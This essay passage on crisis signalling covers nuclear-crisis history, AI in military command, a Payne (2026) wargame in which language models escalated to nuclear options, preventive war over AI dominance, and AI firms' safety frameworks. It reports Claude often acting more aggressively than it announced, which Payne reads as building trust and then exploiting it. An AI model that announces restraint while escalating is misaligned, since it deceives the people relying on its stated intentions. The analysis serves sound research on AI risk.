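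A communication link can correct a mistake if the people using it know about the mistake. An Air Force general recalled that when McNamara heard about the missing U-2, he shouted that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. The general probably embroidered the story, because the two governments set up the hotline only after the crisis. Even with a hotline, Kennedy could not have told Moscow about the U-2 for most of its flight, because nobody had told him about it. A call between capitals would also probably not have reached B-59 in time. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, a weaker version of the joint crisis centre that three American senators had proposed in 1982. Such links are most useful for facts that the other side can check, such as the course of a lost aircraft. They do not make a promise not to attack more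 credible, because a government planning to attack could make the same promise.

A signal is safer if the sender can reverse it. Bombers, unlike missiles in flight, can turn back. But in brinkmanship, a rival may hold out against a reversible signal in the hope that the sender will back down first. Schelling therefore preferred dangers that only the rival's compliance could end. As with any threat, the rival still needs assurance that complying will end the danger. After the main deal in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the American alert continued for weeks, so both sides still ran some of the risk.

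Finally, a rival can judge a threatening act better if it can see where the act will stop. Schelling thought that governments fighting a limited war should make their limits plain, even while they hide their tactics. Kennedy's blockade had a fairly clear limit, because stopping ships at sea was easy to distinguish from attacking Cuba. When American planes fired past the Soviet submarine B-59, the limit was much harder to see from its conning tower. Arkhipov said later that if the captain had simply dived, nobody on board would have asked whether the planes were firing at the submarine or past it.

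## AI systems in nuclear and military crises

On the submarine B-59, an officer had time to notice that the Americans were signalling and to calm his captain. Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, recommend targets and steer vehicles. Using AI may help them catch some errors sooner, but it can leave people less time to correct a mistake, and it makes a rival's moves harder to interpret.

### Fast machines and uncrewed vehicles

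For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran a wargame about a conventional crisis between states with many autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A single exploratory game can reveal such dangers but can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

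If both sides' defences return fire within seconds, they may exchange several rounds before either government hears about the first. A warning shot is useless as a signal if the software that detects it treats it as an attack.

A government may also be unable to tell whether a person chose a rival's action. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Either government could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The government responsible could explain that its software had malfunctioned, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

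Uncrewed vehicles are weak signals of resolve because a state loses little if they are destroyed. Suppose the state in the port example sends a drone worth 10 points. A bluffer that values the port at 40 would also risk the drone, so sending it doesn't show that the state is willing to fight. A ship with 200 sailors puts much more at stake, and their deaths would make it politically hard to back down. For this reason, the RAND study concluded that crewed forces may deter better.

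Losing an unmanned aircraft kills no crew, which can also help to end a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a state that expects such a mild response may shoot at drones more often.

Automated retaliation could make a threat more believable because it creates a danger the government doesn't fully control, which brinkmanship needs. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may gain credibility for this reason. But the rival has to know about the automation, and American leaders didn't know about Perimeter. A system that nobody can stop may also respond to a false alarm.

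### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders of rival states. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, a university institute, the most escalatory model was the only one trained without human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive. Much newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

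Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a more elaborate test in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The games were between two invented states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

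On each of the 329 turns, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value from −95 to 1,000, hidden from the models, with a limited nuclear strike at 450. He counted an action as matching the announcement if their values were within 50 points.

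| Model | Actions matching announcements | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins do not include games that models played against themselves. Claude was fairly honest when little was at stake, with 84% of its actions below 200 matching what it had announced. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went further than announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But sorting turns by what Claude did exaggerates the pattern, because an unusually severe action is more likely to exceed the announcement that came before it.

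At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of them. This figure appears to count every action valued at 450 or more, including threats to destroy cities, which he valued at 850 and 950, so it may overstate how often a model fired a weapon. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

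Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which a rule meant to simulate accidents raised to the maximum. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that this rule could only make actions more severe and did so 46 times. The post adds that even the most aggressive model chose an action of 450 or more at most 11% of the time, which gives a very different impression from the headlines about 95% of games.

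Deadlines made GPT-5.2 escalate much further. Nine games could run for 40 turns, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's most severe action per game had a median score of 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one of those eight, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

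Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. That seems right, but the deadlines may not have caused the difference in behaviour. The games with deadlines also used different, mostly more frightening scenarios, and in one of them the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

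### What the games can tell us

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. Nobody could retaliate after the last turn, so a losing player had little reason to hold back. A person told to win might also have escalated, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and kept its word, and it lost to every other model it faced. Payne takes this as evidence that a reputation for restraint invites aggression. But in Payne's game one side's gain was always the other's loss, so neither could benefit from mutual trust as the peaceful states in Kydd's game do. Payne's game could show the drawbacks of restraint without readiness, but it left out most of what a state hopes to gain by reassuring a rival.

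The announcements were also weaker than real signals. Each model received its opponent's announcement only after both had acted, so the announcement could not deter anything on the same turn. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of explicit conditional threats, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they de-escalated without such a threat.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating such games as a substitute for wargames with people, because wargames exist to study human judgement and models playing each other produce evidence only about models. Panda and Reddie also suspect that the models escalate because of the material they were trained on. The classic texts on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons while officials keep their doubts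 private. If that is why the models escalate, statements meant to frighten a rival may later influence the advice a government gets from its own AI.

Payne had presented the games as a study of "machine psychology". In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), published alongside the study, he wrote that nobody is handing launch codes to a chatbot, but that models are starting to advise human strategists, so how they reason matters in itself. According to the study, the three models behaved very differently after reading the same briefings, so the briefings alone can't explain the results.

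Later tests make it harder to attribute a fixed character to any model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

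The language of the question can also affect a model's recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Neither study repeats Payne's game, so they don't show whether newer models would play it differently.

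The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, reached the less alarming conclusion that nuclear use within one region would not automatically lead to all-out war, though the balance would be fragile. It held an exercise with human players, then ran simulations with a single model trained on the results. The model probably repeated the exercise's assumptions, so the simulations add little independent support.

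These studies give a government good reason to test an AI adviser repeatedly, with different wording and under different pressures, before relying on it. We can't use them to estimate how likely a real crisis is to end in nuclear war, because real leaders can ignore advice and, unlike the models, would have to live with the consequences.

### Promises of human control

Governments have tried to reassure one another by promising that people will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven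 of the nine nuclear-armed states (all except North Korea and Israel) have made some such commitment.

The promise is a weak signal by Kydd's logic, because most leaders want to keep this decision for themselves anyway. But it does constrain a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, because that state gives up the option of automatic retaliation, or at least of openly threatening it.

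The promise is also narrow. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that it covers decisions to use nuclear weapons but not AI elsewhere in the systems that command them. Biden's own policy went further. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that an October 2024 memorandum reiterated that a person should stay "in the loop" for both informing and carrying out those decisions.

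AI can influence a decision without making it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. Suppose an attack is under way during one in every 1,000 checks by a warning system, and the system is right 99% of the time whether or not there is an attack. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%, because false alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one. A president who wants to launch only if that chance is at least 20% should wait, but might launch after taking "99% accurate" to mean a 99% chance of attack. This could happen even if the government kept a promise to leave the decision to a person.

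The two governments have since said more about AI without making the promise easier to check. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, after a two-year gap (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). They met again in September. Afterwards, China said that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States announced talks on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that none of this comes with verification or enforcement. The reporting channel could still be useful after an accident if the government responsible sent evidence that the other could check.

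In November 2026, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* observed that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but had not formally renounced them. The same month, Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for turning this disavowal into operational safeguards.

A rival would find such safeguards hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software in a command post, and a government could change the software after inspectors left. Seeing an officer at the controls would prove little, because the officer might have only a minute to approve the system's recommendation. Exercises would reveal more if visitors could watch crews question a false warning and refuse to act on it, though a government could stage the exercises too. Perry World House thinks AI's commercial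 origins might help, because companies' testing standards are already partly public and an agreement could refer to them without exposing military secrets.

A rival can also judge whether a state needs automation. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait for a person to decide whether to retaliate, so its promise not to automate that decision is easier to believe. A state that could lose its leaders and most of its missiles within half an hour has more reason to automate retaliation, whatever it has promised.

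## Can a state with dominant AI promise restraint?

A government can keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons and still frighten its rivals by getting too far ahead in AI. Their worst fear is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all its rivals and keep doing so. A rival that sees one coming might launch a preventive attack, to stop the leading state from becoming much stronger later, even if that state has threatened no one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of thinking. They find such a war especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate the others.

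### When a rival would attack

Suppose the United States leads in AI. A rival would lose 200 points if the United States dominated it, and 60 points in a preventive war that ended the American project. If the rival puts the chance of domination at *p*, it expects to lose 200*p* by waiting, so it does better to attack when *p* is above 60/200, or 0.3. The numbers are invented, but the condition for attacking comes from Patell and Guest.

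The rival can estimate *p* by multiplying three probabilities: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would be the one to get it, and that the United States would then use it to dominate others.

| Advantage is possible | United States gets it | United States would use it | Chance of domination | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | Attack |
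| 40% | 60% | 50% | 0.12 | Wait |
| 100% | 60% | 50% | 0.30 | Either |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 0.36 | Attack |
| 80% | 90% | 40% | 0.29 | Wait |

A rival that is certain the United States will get the advantage attacks, even though it sees only a 50% chance of American aggression. A second rival sees the same chance of aggression, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the advantage is possible and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so. Its *p* is 0.12, so it waits. It would wait even if it were certain of American aggression, because *p* would be only 0.24. But if a scientific result convinced it that the advantage was possible, *p* would rise to 0.3 and it would be on the edge of attacking, even though the United States had become no more hostile.

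Promises matter most between these extremes. When the first two chances are 80% and 90%, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of aggressive intent is 50%, but waits if it thinks the chance is 40%. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is worth trying, even though no promise could fully reassure a rival that expected the worst. The promise also may not have to last forever, because a rival might expect to catch up.

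The rival could lose far more than 60 points in a war between nuclear powers. If it stood to lose 150, it would wait until *p* was above 0.75. But Patell and Guest warn that a government afraid for its country's survival might accept even a risk of nuclear war. The example also leaves out the possibility that the leader starts the war. Burdette and Demelash also consider that danger in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, since a state might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for itself as well as to deny them to others.

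### Would the advantage be decisive?

The argument that AI could give one state a decisive advantage depends largely on speed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A state that started one might turn a lead of a few months into sole possession of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. That state could then develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation.

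James Fearon doubts this. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that this would require AI to make possible either a strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test, so even a very intelligent system couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. If missile defences became that good, a nuclear state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

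Economic growth wouldn't solve the problem. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon also points out that a brilliant weapon design is useless until people build factories and reorganise armed forces around it.

This is a good argument that the leader couldn't safely count on a disarming strike, but it is less reassuring about what a frightened rival might do. Fearon himself accepts that AI could weaken today's retaliatory forces and set off a costly race to restore them, and he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

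There is little firm evidence about those beliefs. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI closely enough that its fears will roughly match the facts, but adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical of large language models than Americans are. In February 2026, Mazarr noted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. By the arithmetic above, this scepticism may have done more to protect the United States than any American statement about its intentions.

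### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the temptation to attack a rival's AI projects could serve as a deterrent. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, and refrains from making its own bid because it expects the same treatment. Sabotage could escalate from covert operations that spoil a model's training to the physical destruction of data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a stand-off might arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

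The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. MAIM instead relies on sabotaging a rival's AI project before it does harm. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the objection that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state may hold back because it expects sabotage, even if it could never prove who was responsible.

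Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that most AI companies' security is too lax to stop well-resourced spies from learning what the companies are doing. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. But a data centre's size and heat reveal only that it exists, and companies have good reasons to improve their security. If they stop theft, they will also remove the visibility that MAIM needs.

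Researchers also disagree about red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the line and argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Some object that a recursion might finish within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years.

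Recursion is a clearer line than "AGI", but it is still a matter of degree. If a company's AI did nearly all the research while a few people approved the results, the company could call the work supervised and a rival could call it autonomous. The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a blackout.

Critics also worry about escalation. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe. If governments took it seriously anyway, each would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over an ambiguous sign. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these pressures come from the race itself, and that smaller, graduated steps, talks about limits, and inspections would reduce them. They compare MAIM with unplanned attacks, while Mazarr compares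 it with mutual promises not to attack.

Rehman and colleagues also objected that a state would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. Under the earlier condition, a state complies with a threat if (*p* − *q*)*D* > *c*, where *p* and *q* are the chances of punishment after defying and after complying, *D* is the damage from punishment, and *c* is the loss from complying. If *c* equals *D*, no threat is enough, even one that is certain to be carried out after defiance and never after compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can target only the riskiest methods. If a state would lose a fifth as much by giving up automated research as by being sabotaged, it would comply whenever defiance raised its chance of being sabotaged by more than 20 percentage points.

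MAIM also requires assuring a state that rivals will leave its project alone if it stays within the limit. Secrecy makes that assurance harder to give, because a rival could quietly sabotage a compliant project just to get ahead. If a training run then failed, the state might not know whether the cause was an accident, a punishment or a broken promise. Sabotage may frighten a state that can't tell who did it, but the state needs to know the source of a failure to learn that complying is safe.

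### Why the usual signals fail

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a promise of restraint is no alternative, because states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence not to use it against them. They say American assurances would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that states could build trust deliberately, which this argument overlooks. They ask how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if its AI made that easy.

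They identify two obstacles. The first is a power shift. The United States must make a promise now about what it will do when it is far stronger, and a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial then. The second is a type shift, in which a restrained government becomes aggressive, either because new leaders take office or because the old ones change their minds once domination is possible. Most signalling models assume that a sender's type is fixed.

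In their appendices, they test the four kinds of cost that Quek identified. Suppose the United States too would lose 60 points in a preventive war, and domination would be worth 100 points to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 60 points to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 160, because it would also gain 100 from dominating the rival later. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Kydd's concessions worked when an exploitative state had less to gain from being trusted than a trustworthy one did, but here the aggressive government has more to gain.

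Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state incurs them whether or not it keeps its word. Tying hands can work because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 100 points, even an aggressive government gains nothing by using its advantage, so the rival doesn't need to know whether the government is aggressive. A reducible cost has the same effect if the United States hands over something worth at least 100 points and can recover it only by showing restraint.

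A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains by it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated them might no longer care. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully, though probably not enough to deter it from breaking its promise.

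A penalty could also reveal which type of government is making the promise, but only under odd conditions. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be at least 160 points, and the aggressive government would have to expect to lose at least 60 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival would catch up. That government would then rather fight at once than make a promise it would have to keep.

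Patell and Guest conclude that a type shift can undo even a promise backed by a penalty. Under their condition, the rival in the example attacks if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive. That seems too pessimistic when the penalty is large enough, because the penalty would restrain a newly aggressive government as well as one that was aggressive from the start. The shift is a serious problem when the promise rests on the character of the people in office, or when later leaders value domination at more than the 100 points the penalty was meant to cancel.

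Instead of relying on penalties, a state could make it impossible for itself to dominate others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, or AI that refuses to use them whoever gives the order. A rival would have to verify this for every model it knew about and rule out secret ones. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits, unless each generation passed them on. Nobody knows how to ensure that, and making a model's goals so hard to change would also make it harder for developers to correct their own mistakes.

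### Making the promise harder to break

Patell and Guest examine several ways to put these ideas into practice. One uses model specifications, documents that developers already publish to set out how they want a model to behave. The United States could have developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty, a principle it has accepted in the UN Charter. This would cost little, and other countries could easily read the commitment. But users can often get models to do things their developers forbade, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply remove its refusals. The American armed forces could also use a version with different rules. A rival would be more likely to notice the safeguard's removal if the procedures for changing the specification were published and any removal led to an audit.

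Rivals may treat American companies as arms of the state whatever the government does. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at Go, Chinese military researchers linked the company's abilities to American power. A specification that bound only the government's own models would leave much of that suspicion in place.

Legislative oversight would be easier to see. The United States could require the president to consult Congress before launching a first strike, which would give opponents of the strike a chance to object and might make breaking a promise more politically damaging. But presidents have often used force without asking Congress. The Trump administration said it didn't need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A new law's wording would also matter. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than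 a week, and an attack by AI systems might do neither. Covert action is another gap, since a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and, in some circumstances, keep the wider intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely.

Patell and Guest also suggest more oversight of the secret programmes that would develop AI-derived weapons. They acknowledge that a rival might infer from new rules that the weapons were coming. In the example, this would raise the rival's estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage was possible, which could outweigh any reassurance the rules gave it about American intentions.

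A more ambitious measure is collateral. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids the problem that, with most deposits, an aggressive government could wait until it got its money back and then attack. The chips are also something a rival could verify by counting, unlike a president's intentions. But chips lose value as better ones appear, and an AI-driven economy might replace them easily. The United States might also take them by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. For a penalty of 100 points, the deposit would probably have to be enormous, and Patell and Guest doubt that Washington would agree to anything like it today.

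They also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987. The locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they only stop individuals from acting without permission, not the state. An active shield would have to recognise an attack reliably even when its owner or an enemy was trying to fool it. It would also reassure nobody if the state kept plenty of ordinary weapons. A weapon that switches itself off outside a set area has a simpler test, since it only has to detect its own location. But a long-range missile that shut down on entering enemy airspace would be useless for retaliation, so its owner would give up readiness to gain restraint.

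None of these measures would reassure a rival that was certain the United States had the advantage and intended to use it. Together they might lower a doubtful rival's estimate from 50% to 40%, which is enough in some of the cases above, but nobody has tested this. The closest evidence is the survey by Cebul and colleagues, in which Americans found China's assurances somewhat more credible when China had a record of keeping an agreement.

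A promise about intentions does not rule out an accident. IAPS points out that if the United States failed to control a superintelligence, it could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American domination. A rival that mainly feared this outcome would want evidence that the United States could control its AI, and would find little reassurance in even a sincere pledge to respect its sovereignty.

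### Leaving less to gain from an attack

Some American analysts would rely less on promises. *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in January 2026, uses "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. It argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence still protects the United States. An American government that believed this would have little reason to attack a Chinese AI project. China might not be reassured, though, because the paper also recommends looser regulation of American AI companies and more AI-enabled weapons in place of soldiers. If China is worried about falling behind, it could see these policies as an attempt to gain the advantage it fears.

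Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He admits that there is too little trust for this to work alone, so he also recommends better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling behind, and above all resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and other harm from AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment would offer total dominance or a clear reason for war. An intelligence recursion would undermine this forecast by squeezing the steps into a short time. A government would also be most tempted to break its promise not to attack once its estimate of *p* had passed the threshold, which is when the promise matters most.

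*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Under this strategy, the United States would protect its AI industry from disruption and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The strategy works under a wider range of assumptions than Mazarr's because it doesn't depend on AI progress being gradual.

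Resilience changes the rival's calculation without requiring trust. The example assumed that a preventive war would certainly end the American project. If it had only a 50% chance of doing so, the rival would lose 60 points and still face half the original danger, so it would do better to attack only when *p* was above 0.6. Even the rival that was sure of the American advantage and put the chance of aggression at 50% would then wait. Schelling's padlock reasoning implies that the United States should also want its rivals to have defences that would hold against American AI, because they would then have less reason to fear domination.

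Protection takes time to build, however, and an aggressive government would want it as much as a restrained one. A rival that watched the United States disperse and harden its data centres might decide to attack while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. But leaving the data centres exposed keeps the threshold at 0.3, and one alarming intelligence report could push a rival past it.

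## How AI companies signal capability and caution

Foreign governments get much of their evidence about how powerful American AI is, and how carefully its owners handle it, from companies' product launches, safety reports and promises. Companies rarely intend these signals for foreign governments and are usually trying to win customers, raise money, hire researchers or stay on good terms with their own government.

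### One release, several audiences

Suppose a company releases a model with a long report on its dangers, and says it held the model back for six months of tests. Customers learn that the model is powerful and probably safe to use. Investors learn that the company had something strong enough to need that much testing. Researchers looking for a job see an employer that takes risks seriously, and officials see less need for new laws. A competitor mostly learns that it has fallen behind, and may cut its own tests short to catch up.

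Having several audiences also makes caution harder to interpret. Suppose delaying a release for safety tests costs a company 50 points in lost sales, and a reputation for caution is worth 30 points to a careless company because it keeps regulators away. The careless company won't delay, so a delay is good evidence of real caution. But if news of the delay also attracts customers and recruits worth another 30 points, the careless company gains 10 points overall by delaying, so it delays too. Outsiders then can't infer a company's motives from the delay, though they still benefit from the tests.

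A warning can also serve as an advertisement, as with Mythos Preview. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in a leaked share prospectus, while telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, so the warning was not simply advertising.

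Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks companies can put these audiences to good use, an idea he calls the "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "almost without fail" become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice whether or not it affected their choice, giving the rival a false impression of what recruits want.

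CSET's 2023 paper *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, was an early attempt to apply the theory of costly signals to AI companies. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude, both released in March 2023. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months and published a "system card" describing the dangers its testers found. But it had launched ChatGPT four months earlier, and other companies were hurrying to catch up. *Decoding Intentions* concluded that the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed the caution signalled by the system card.

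Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 but did not release it, saying later that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI. "Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper, called this a costly signal of restraint because Anthropic gave up a chance to be first. However, Anthropic explained its reasons only in March 2023, so for most of the delay its rivals had nothing to respond to. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the paper's criticism of the company.

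### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 the main AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. A framework typically lists worrying abilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with those abilities must have. A published framework constrains the company a little, because breaking it is embarrassing. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the state can also fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. But that is a small sum for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and they can rewrite their frameworks.

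Some frameworks also let the company relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. Anthropic's October 2024 framework said it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability level without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised that in this case it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It said it would make such a change only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

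There is a good argument for such clauses. A promise to hold back while a reckless competitor takes the whole market would be hard to believe, and keeping it might only put that competitor in charge. But the clauses make each company's restraint depend on the least careful company. If five companies each independently had a 90% chance of keeping to their frameworks, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one company would lapse and give the rest an excuse to do the same. A company looking for an excuse could also exaggerate a rival's bad behavior.

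In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version in February 2026 dropped this promise, *Time* magazine reported. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to publishing regular reports on risk, and to delaying development if it both led the race and saw a significant danger of catastrophe. When several companies are close together, each can honestly believe that another is ahead, so under a condition like this none of them would have to stop.

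### The Pentagon dispute

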